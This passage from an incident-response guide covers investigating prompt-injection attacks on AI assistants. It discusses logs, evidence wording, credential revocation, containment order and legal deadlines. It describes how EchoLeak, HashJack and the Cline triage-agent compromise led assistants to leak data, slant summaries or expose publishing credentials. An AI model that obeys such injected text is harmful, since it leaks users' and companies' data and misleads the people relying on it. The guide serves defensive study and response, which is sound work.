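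The clues would have been in the contents of records that looked routine. A reviewer could compare the retrieved items with the user's question, inspect links in the saved response and look for data in full web addresses. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping logs of prompts, sources and outgoing traffic for this purpose.

Aim Labs discovered the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Problems of this kind have continued. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported in August that a researcher had made the chatbot Grok leak users' chats, days after a similar finding about Copilot. Grok was still leaking data then, two months after its developers had learned of the flaw.

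An injection that only changes an answer can leave even less evidence. In the original version of the finance analyst's scenario, which Microsoft published in March 2026, the instructions after the # sign only slant the summary. The tool runs no code, sends no email and transmits no data outside the company. A review of access and configuration records could therefore find nothing even though the attack had worked.

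The instructions never reach the news site's web server. *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025), the research behind Microsoft's scenario, adds that network intrusion detection also misses them because they are not in the traffic to the site. The page itself is genuine and unaltered.

The full link may still be in the email to the analyst, the browser's history or the assembled prompt. Comparing the summary with the article could reveal the slant, though a poor summary does not prove an injection. In Microsoft's scenario, the company had not approved the tool, so its security team might have no prompt log. In that case, the team would first check the analyst's computer and mailbox.

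After Simonovich reported the flaw in their browser assistants, Microsoft reported a fix for Copilot in Edge on 27 October 2025, and Perplexity applied its final fix for the Comet browser on 18 November. Google marked the report on Gemini in Chrome "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", and the issue remained unresolved on 25 November. In Comet, the hidden text could also make the assistant send account details to an outside address, which should produce an outgoing request that a network log could record.

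### How much a clean log lowers the probability

A clean review should make misuse seem less likely, but how much less depends on how often the logs would have revealed it. Suppose the team thought misuse was 40% likely before opening the logs, and suppose a review would uncover such misuse 70% of the time.

In 1,000 comparable cases, 400 would involve misuse. The review would uncover 280 of them and miss 120. The 600 cases without misuse would also produce clean reviews, so 120 of the 720 clean reviews, or about 17%, would have missed misuse. If the review uncovered 95% of misuse, it would miss only 20 cases, and the figure would fall to 20 out of 620, or about 3%.

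With p as the starting probability and d as the share of misuse that a review would uncover, the probability of misuse after a clean review is:

p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + (1 − p))

| Probability before the review | After a clean review that would uncover 70% | After a clean review that would uncover 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 55% | 17% |

The calculation assumes that the starting estimate doesn't already take the log results into account. It also assumes that a review always comes back clean when there was no misuse. The second assumption matters little here, because if one in ten harmless cases produced a false finding, the 17% would become 18%.

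The estimate of d matters more, and teams can easily set it too high. It has to account for every way a record can fail. For example, if there is a 90% chance that the log recorded the event, a 90% chance that the record still exists and an 86% chance that the reviewer would recognise it, the review would uncover about 70% of misuse. Even a log with excellent coverage is much less useful if the hostile action looked like normal work.

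Searching a second log helps only if it could reveal misuse that the first search missed. If the probability of misuse is 40% beforehand and each search detects 70% of misuse, one clean result would reduce that probability to about 17%. Two independent searches would together miss only 9% of misuse, so a second clean result would reduce the probability to about 6%. If both logs depend on the same faulty source, the second clean result adds nothing and the probability stays at about 17%.

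Using one value of d for every kind of attack is also risky. Suppose the 40% consists of a 20% chance that someone took data and a 20% chance that an injection only distorted answers, and that the access logs would reveal 95% of thefts but only 5% of distorted answers. After a clean review, the probability of theft falls to about 1%, while the probability of distorted answers rises slightly, to 24%. The team could reasonably stop looking for stolen files and start rereading the answers.

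None of these inputs comes from a measured rate, so a formal report should not present a result such as "17%" as a measurement. The calculation is more useful for deciding whether to spend another day obtaining a missing log.

### Wording a negative finding

"No evidence found" means that a search returned nothing. "Evidence of no access" is a stronger claim. It requires a log that was working for the whole period and would have recorded the access. A permission history can also support the claim if it shows that the account could not have opened the file.

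Published statements often blur the difference between finding no evidence of exploitation and establishing that none occurred. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft had "no evidence of in-the-wild exploitation" of EchoLeak. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft says the flaw "has not been exploited in the wild". Microsoft runs the service and can search records that its customers cannot, so its finding carries weight. Readers could judge it better if Microsoft had also stated which records it searched and how far back they went.

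Suppose a company suspects that its recruiting agent opened a payroll folder between 1 and 17 March, but the folder's access log starts on 10 March. The findings for 1 to 9 March need different wording from those for 10 to 17 March.

| Period | What the records support | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| 10–17 March | Evidence of no access | "The recruiting agent did not open the payroll folder. The folder's access log is complete for these dates, includes known visits by payroll staff, and contains no entry for the agent." |
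| 1–9 March | No evidence found | "We found no sign that the agent opened the payroll folder. The folder's access log for these dates is missing, and the records we searched might not show such access. We cannot rule it out." |

It would be wrong to conclude that no data was accessed at any point in the period, because the folder's log cannot support that claim for dates before 10 March. The claim is also too broad for later dates, because the review covered only one folder and one agent.

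The report should then list the records that the team could not examine, with the reason and the effect on the finding.

| Unavailable record | Dates | Reason | What it could have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll folder's access log | 1–9 March | Logging was off | Files the agent opened |
| Prompts and responses | 1–12 March | The company deletes them after 30 days | Hidden text in a CV, or a distorted score |
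| Provider's log of the agent's web requests | 1–17 March | The provider has not replied | Data sent from the provider's servers |

In this example, the company still has no basis for saying that the agent scored candidates fairly before 13 March. A recruiter could rescore the CVs from those days by hand, which would fix any distorted scores even if nobody finds the cause.

Reviewers should date each finding and state which record could change it. Microsoft corrected its account of the Storm-0558 attack six months after publishing it. Because the company left the original text on the page, readers could see exactly which statement the correction replaced.

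## What should the identity and infrastructure teams do, and in what order?

The security team usually leads the response to a suspected prompt injection, but it rarely controls every system it needs. In many organisations, an identity team manages accounts, keys and permissions, while an infrastructure team runs servers, networks and cloud settings. If each team acts as soon as it hears of the problem, one may erase a record that another needs, or alert an intruder who still has a second way in. The teams usually do better to gather their records first and then contain the attack together.

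### The first hours

1. Security opens a case and names an incident commander, who directs the response. It notes when the company became aware of the problem, because legal deadlines may run from that moment. It also places a forensic hold on the logs and starts copying the records that will disappear soonest.
2. Identity lists every user, service identity, key, access token and third-party grant that the application could use. A third-party grant lets an outside application act in someone's account, such as a scheduling tool that can read a recruiter's email.
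3. Meanwhile, infrastructure exports the live configuration and saves the network, proxy and firewall records.
4. The teams compare their findings and agree which credentials, tools and connections to cut off, and when.
5. They carry out the plan together and test that each measure worked.

The identity team should first list the credentials without changing them. The list should include every credential the application could have used, even those with no logged use, because some logs may be missing. It should also include the credentials of other systems that share storage with the application.

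The order of containment steps matters most for keys. Suppose hidden text keeps making an agent print its API key. If the identity team issues a new key while the agent is still reading that text, the agent may print that key too. The identity team can revoke the old key immediately, but it should disable the tool or remove the text before issuing a replacement.

### When to act before the copies are finished

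Harm is active if data is still leaving, an agent is still sending messages or payments, or an intruder is still creating accounts. In these cases the team should contain the attack first and finish copying the evidence afterwards. The team rarely needs to act this quickly over a single unwanted email sent the day before.

OWASP suggests scoring an incident from 1 to 4 on several kinds of impact and using the highest score as its severity. An incident that scores 2 for lost functions and 4 for exposed data is therefore critical. For a critical incident, OWASP's example targets are less than 15 minutes for the first containment steps, less than four hours for removing the cause and less than eight hours for restoring service.

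Few teams could copy everything in 15 minutes, so they should decide beforehand what on-call staff may do without asking for approval. Even 15 minutes can be too long, as in the November 2025 intrusion that Sysdig observed, where the intruder became an administrator in under ten minutes.

In an emergency, the best measure stops the harm while destroying the least evidence. The team could disable the agent's web-request tool, block the outside address or deny the service identity all permissions. Someone should record the exact time of each step and the account used, because the changes and the resulting failed calls will appear in the same logs as the attack.

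### What to send with a request

A message that asks colleagues to "check the logs for anything odd" will probably get a slow and vague reply. In the constructed case of the purchasing assistant, which opened files about other suppliers and sent data to a new address, the security team could send this:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Case and contact | Case 118; the incident commander's phone number |
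| Time window in UTC | 3 November, 09:30 to 12:00 |
| Trace identifiers | a91f, for the request that began at 09:41:07 |
| Identities | The buyer's account and the assistant's service identity |
| Addresses | The assistant's server, and the new destination, 203.0.113.25 |
| Suspected action | Text in a supplier's document may have made the assistant open four files and send 38 KB outside the company |
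| Limits | No restarts, resets or revocations until the incident commander agrees |
| Deadline | A first answer by 13:00 UTC, even if it is incomplete |

The window should start before the first suspicious event and end well after the last one, to allow for clock errors and delayed effects. The suspected action is deliberately worded with "may" because a colleague who assumes the injection happened might search only for records that support it.

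OWASP recommends a second communication channel outside the organisation's systems, such as Signal or WhatsApp. This is particularly useful if the suspect assistant can read company email, because an emailed plan could end up in its prompts. The hostile text should go in a restricted file, with a warning not to give it to an AI assistant.

The same details can accompany questions to everyone involved:

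| Recipient | Question | What the answer helps decide |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which users, service identities, keys, access tokens and grants could the assistant use at 09:41 UTC? | What to revoke |
| Identity | Has any of them since created a user, key or grant, or taken on another role? | Whether the list is complete |
| Identity | When does each access token expire, and can you end it sooner? | How long an intruder could keep access |
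| Identity | What will stop working if you revoke each credential? | The order of revocation |
| Infrastructure | What did the assistant's server connect to, and how much data did it send? | Whether data left the company |
| Infrastructure | Has any other system contacted 203.0.113.25? | Whether the attack reached other applications |
| Infrastructure | Which settings, code and documents have changed since the last approved release? | What to restore |
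| Infrastructure | Which records would a restart erase? | What to copy first |
| Application's owner | Does the assistant ever need other suppliers' bank details? | Whether the action had a legitimate purpose |
| Application's owner | Which work depends on the assistant, and can staff do it by hand? | The cost of taking it offline |
| Model provider | Did you change the model or its filters during this window? | Whether an update explains the behaviour |
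| Model provider | Which records of these requests do you hold, and will you preserve them? | Whether missing evidence still exists |
| Legal and privacy | Do the four files contain personal data, and whose? | Whether privacy law applies |
| Legal and privacy | Whom do laws or contracts require us to tell, and by when? | The external deadlines |

Each reply should name the log that the person searched and the dates it covers.

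### Why an access token can outlive a password reset

When someone signs in, the sign-in service checks the password and issues an access token with an expiry time. Many other services check only the token's signature and expiry time, so they continue to accept it after the user changes the password. If an intruder obtains a one-hour token at 10:05 and the user resets the password at 10:20, the intruder may have another 45 minutes of access.

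Applications often also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that they exchange for new access tokens. If the password reset doesn't cancel it, access can continue long after the first hour. Some products cancel refresh tokens after a reset, and some services check for revoked sessions while a token is still valid. The identity team can check what happens in their own systems by signing in to a test account, resetting the password and seeing what still works.

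| Identity measure | What it stops | What may survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting a password | New sign-ins with the old password | API keys, third-party grants and existing access tokens |
| Ending sessions | Further use of a signed-in browser or application | Access tokens that services accept until they expire |
| Revoking a grant | An outside application's requests for new access tokens | Access tokens that it already holds |
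| Replacing a key | Use of the old key, once someone has revoked it | Sessions that an intruder started with the old key |
| Narrowing permissions | Actions that the identity no longer needs | Actions that its work still requires |

On AWS, deleting the key that someone used to start a role session doesn't end that session. To block the session, an administrator can add a rule that denies every request made with credentials issued before a chosen time. This also blocks any application using the role until it gets new credentials. An intruder who can still get new credentials, for example through a flaw in a web server, will get past the rule, so the infrastructure team has to fix the flaw first.

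Narrowing permissions is often the quickest measure, because AWS checks them at each request and the change affects sessions that are already open. It can also stay in place after the incident, since an assistant that summarises suppliers' documents does not need to read the finance system's password.

These measures can destroy evidence too. Deleting a user may remove the list of keys and permissions attached to the account, and revoking a grant may remove the record of what it allowed. The identity team should export those details first and, where possible, disable an account instead of deleting it.

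### One intruder with 19 identities

The November 2025 intrusion began with a stolen key, not a prompt injection, and disabling that key alone would not have been enough. Brucato and Clark report that the key's owner could edit Lambda functions. The intruder changed the code of a function that ran with administrator permissions and obtained a new key for an existing administrator.

The intruder then used six roles in 14 separate sessions, and five user accounts. Counting each session and each user as an identity gives the total of 19. The intruder took over four existing users by creating new keys for them. The fifth user was a new account called "backdoor-admin" with full administrator permissions.

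If the victim had disabled only the first key, the new keys, the new administrator and any unexpired role sessions would still have worked. Brucato and Clark point out that an intruder needs only one identity that is still active to keep access.

The intruder had also prepared ways to regain access. One script would have created a public web address that gave new AWS credentials to anyone who visited it, but the intruder lost access before deploying it. Another would have started a server with an open remote-access page, which could have worked even after the victim revoked every AWS credential. The infrastructure team therefore has to look for new servers and functions while the identity team looks for new accounts.

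A search by network address would have missed much of this activity, because the intruder used a tool that changed the source address for each request. It is more reliable to follow how one identity led to another:

1. Start with the identity behind the first suspicious event.
2. Search the audit log for anything it did that could create access. In CloudTrail, useful event names include CreateUser, CreateAccessKey, AssumeRole and those that begin with UpdateFunctionCode.
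3. Add every new user, key, role session, function and server to the list.
4. Repeat the search for each addition until it produces nothing new.

The teams should then disable everything on the list at nearly the same time. If they disable one key at 10:00 and the next at 10:20, the intruder has 20 minutes to use the second key to create a third. An injected agent could leave a similar trail if its service identity had permission to create users or keys.

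### Cline's replaced credential

Identity staff also have to prove that a revoked credential no longer works. Cline, which makes an open-source coding assistant of the same name, learned this in February 2026. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and *Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describe the case.

On 21 December 2025, Cline added an AI agent to sort the problem reports that people file in its GitHub repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, so a report's title could carry a prompt injection. The agent could also run commands on the machine that processed the report.

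A review of the agent's own permissions, which were few, would have missed the risk from a shared cache. The agent's job shared this cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the nightly job that published test versions of Cline's software. An attacker who controlled the agent could plant altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them and copy that job's publishing credentials.

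| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately |
| 9 February | Khan publishes it after receiving no substantive reply; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they have working Cline credentials; Khan passes this on |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old publishing credentials |
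| 17 February | Someone uses an old credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool |

The replacement had failed for npm, the public registry that distributes the tool. Cline explains that staff deleted the wrong credential and left the exposed one active. They then checked the organisation's management page on npm. It showed no active credentials, but it did not list the exposed one.

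The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, the AI agent mentioned earlier, which is legitimate software that Cline's users had not asked for. The rest of the package was unchanged apart from its version number, and Cline reports that the intruder took no user data.

A prompt injection probably exposed the credential, but this is unproven. Cline's account explains how someone could have obtained it that way. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, but could not tell whether the intruder had entered through the agent, which was "the most obvious path". To settle the question, an investigator would need the hostile report, a record of the agent running the report's commands and a cache entry from the same run.

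Cline had also audited its releases by 11 February and found that all 41 versions on npm matched its source code. The audit did not test whether the old credential still worked, so it could not show whether the next release would be safe. Cline's new procedure requires staff to test the credential or match its fingerprint, and the company no longer uses long-lived credentials to publish on npm.

Before revoking a key, a team should record its identifier or a hash of it. Afterwards, someone should make a harmless request with the old key from a known machine, confirm that the service rejects it and note the time. If an outsider warns that a credential still works, as happened on 10 February, the team should repeat the test immediately.

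### Infrastructure measures and the evidence they can destroy

| Measure | What it stops | Evidence at risk | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling a tool | Further actions through that tool | The agent's session, if the change forces a restart | Copy the session and memory first |
| Blocking a destination | Further transfers to that address | The content of later attempts | Keep logging blocked requests |
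| Restoring the configuration | Altered prompts, filters and tool lists | The attacker's wording and settings | Export the altered version |
| Quarantining a document | New requests that would retrieve it | The stored text, and details of who added it and when | Copy the file, its database entries and its history |
| Rebuilding a server | Malicious programs on that server | Running programs, temporary files and local logs | Disconnect the server and copy its memory and disk |

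CoSAI's guide includes a sample procedure in which the response depends on the source of the injection. If a user typed it, the procedure calls for suspending that user's session for human review. If it came from retrieved content, the procedure calls for filtering or removing that content. If it was in an agent's configuration, the procedure calls for taking the agent offline. The procedure has no separate step for making forensic copies, which CoSAI recommends elsewhere in the guide, so a team that adopts it should add that step ahead of any removal.

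CoSAI's procedure for poisoned memory has a safer order. The first step is to suspend access to the suspicious part of the memory and alert the response team. Analysts then compare that part with earlier harmless entries before anyone deletes or relabels it. The same order suits a suspicious document. The infrastructure team can remove a CV from search results while keeping the file, then look for copies. A vector database may hold the CV as several passages, and deleting the original file doesn't always delete them.

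Blocking a destination doesn't work against every attack. EchoLeak used a Microsoft address that staff needed for work, and ShadowLeak bypassed the customer's network. In a case like ShadowLeak, the identity team can do more by revoking the grant that connects the assistant to the mailbox.

### Who can take the model offline?

CoSAI and OWASP both provide example responsibility tables. These distinguish the person who does a task from the person accountable for it, who has the final say and answers for the result.

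| Task | CoSAI | OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| Technical investigation | An AI engineer does it and is accountable | Incident responders do it; the security lead is accountable |
| Taking a model offline or returning to an earlier version | An AI engineer does it; the incident commander is accountable | Model operations staff return to an earlier version; the engineering lead is accountable |
| Telling people outside the company | Communications staff do it; legal and compliance staff are accountable | Legal staff report breaches; the general counsel is accountable |
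| Judging the effect on the business | Not listed | The product owner does it; the head of the business unit is accountable |

In CoSAI's table, the incident commander decides whether to take a model offline, an engineer carries out the decision, legal staff advise and communications staff are informed. OWASP's guide is less clear about who decides. Its table makes the engineering lead accountable for returning to an earlier version and the security lead accountable for containment, but another part assigns the decision to use the kill switch to a "Model Governance Lead".

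Having three possible decision-makers could delay the response by an hour if an incident happens at three in the morning. CoSAI's arrangement is better for emergencies, provided that the incident commander has a named deputy. The application's owner should have a say if there is time, because OWASP advises checking first whether critical work depends on the model's output. In a small company, one person may hold several of these roles. For organisations with fewer than 200 employees, OWASP suggests a response group of five to seven people, some of whom have other jobs.

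Neither table has a row for an identity or infrastructure team. An organisation that copies either table should add at least "revoke credentials" and "block connections", name a team to do each, and make the incident commander accountable for both.

Taking the model offline may also be the wrong measure. It doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen key on other services, and disabling a single tool may stop the harm while staff keep using the rest of the application.

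CoSAI assigns some duties to the model's provider, including the model's robustness, its built-in guardrails and the security of the servers that run it. The customer is responsible for prompts, retrieved content, the application's own filters and detecting incidents, so a company should not expect its provider to notice hidden text in a CV. OWASP suggests that large organisations agree in advance with their cloud providers how to isolate a model quickly.

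### Reporting deadlines in December 2026

If personal data may have been involved, the first deadline to check in Europe is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. As Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) explains, a company must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach. It doesn't have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay.

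Under GDPR's 72-hour limit, a company that becomes aware of a breach at 14:00 on Tuesday has until 14:00 on Friday to report it, even if the log review is unfinished. The company can report what it knows by then and send further details later. An early report might state that an assistant sent 38 KB from four files to an unknown recipient, and that the company is still identifying the people named in those files.

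Privacy staff should also see cases in which no data left the system. GDPR's definition of a breach covers unlawful alteration of personal data as well as disclosure, so they may need to assess an injection that changed candidates' records.

The deadline may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring reports only when the risk to people is high, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported the next day that the Council would enter negotiations. *Digital Omnibus*, by Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, describes a pause in the European Parliament's talks because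 of a dispute within its largest group. The 72-hour rule therefore still applies, and a company that already plans for 96 hours risks reporting late.

One incident can fall under several laws. Taylor Wessing lists other EU rules that require their own incident reports, including NIS2 for essential services, DORA for financial companies and the Cyber Resilience Act for digital products. Some deadlines are shorter than GDPR's. NIS2, for example, requires an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. CoSAI notes that all 50 US states have their own breach laws, and separate federal rules cover health and financial data.

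Contracts with customers may set further deadlines. Legal staff should list every deadline on the first day, note when each one started, and then tell security which facts each report needs. These usually include how many people the data concerned, what kind of data it was and whether anyone outside the company received it.

### Restoring service and closing the case

CoSAI recommends restoring service gradually, with leadership approval at the main stages. The incident commander can reasonably allow the first stage when these conditions hold:

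- The team has quarantined every known copy of the hostile text, or has disabled the tools that made it dangerous.
- Every exposed credential has failed a test, and the application has new ones with only the permissions it needs.
- The live configuration matches the approved copy.
- The saved injection no longer causes the harmful action in many repeated runs with simulated tools.
- A test request appears in every log that the investigation needed, including any that were off during the attack.
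- The application's owner accepts the remaining risk.

The purchasing assistant could return in stages. In the first week it might be limited to summarising documents that a buyer uploads. File search could return next, restricted to the supplier in question. Web requests to a short list of approved addresses could follow. OWASP recommends extra monitoring and rate limits during this period. Passing the tests does not show that the assistant will resist a differently worded injection, so it should return with fewer permissions than before.

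Some applications should stay offline. Cline permanently removed its report-sorting agent and decided that any later automation would have read-only access and no ability to run commands.

Closing the case requires more than a working service. Before closing it, the incident commander should be able to confirm the following:

- The written account explains each suspicious action or lists it as unexplained.
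- Every identity on the list has an outcome, such as "revoked and tested" or "checked, no sign of misuse".
- Legal staff have recorded each decision to notify or not to notify, with the reason.
- Any provider involved has described its fix in writing. OWASP recommends asking for such a statement and checking the corrected version independently.
- Each temporary block or exception has an end date or has become a permanent rule.
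- The forensic copies have an owner and a deletion date, and someone has lifted the hold on routine deletion.
- Each remaining repair has an owner and a deadline.

CoSAI suggests holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident. The teams should reopen the case if a late log entry contradicts the written account, if a provider corrects its findings, or if anyone reports that an old credential still works.
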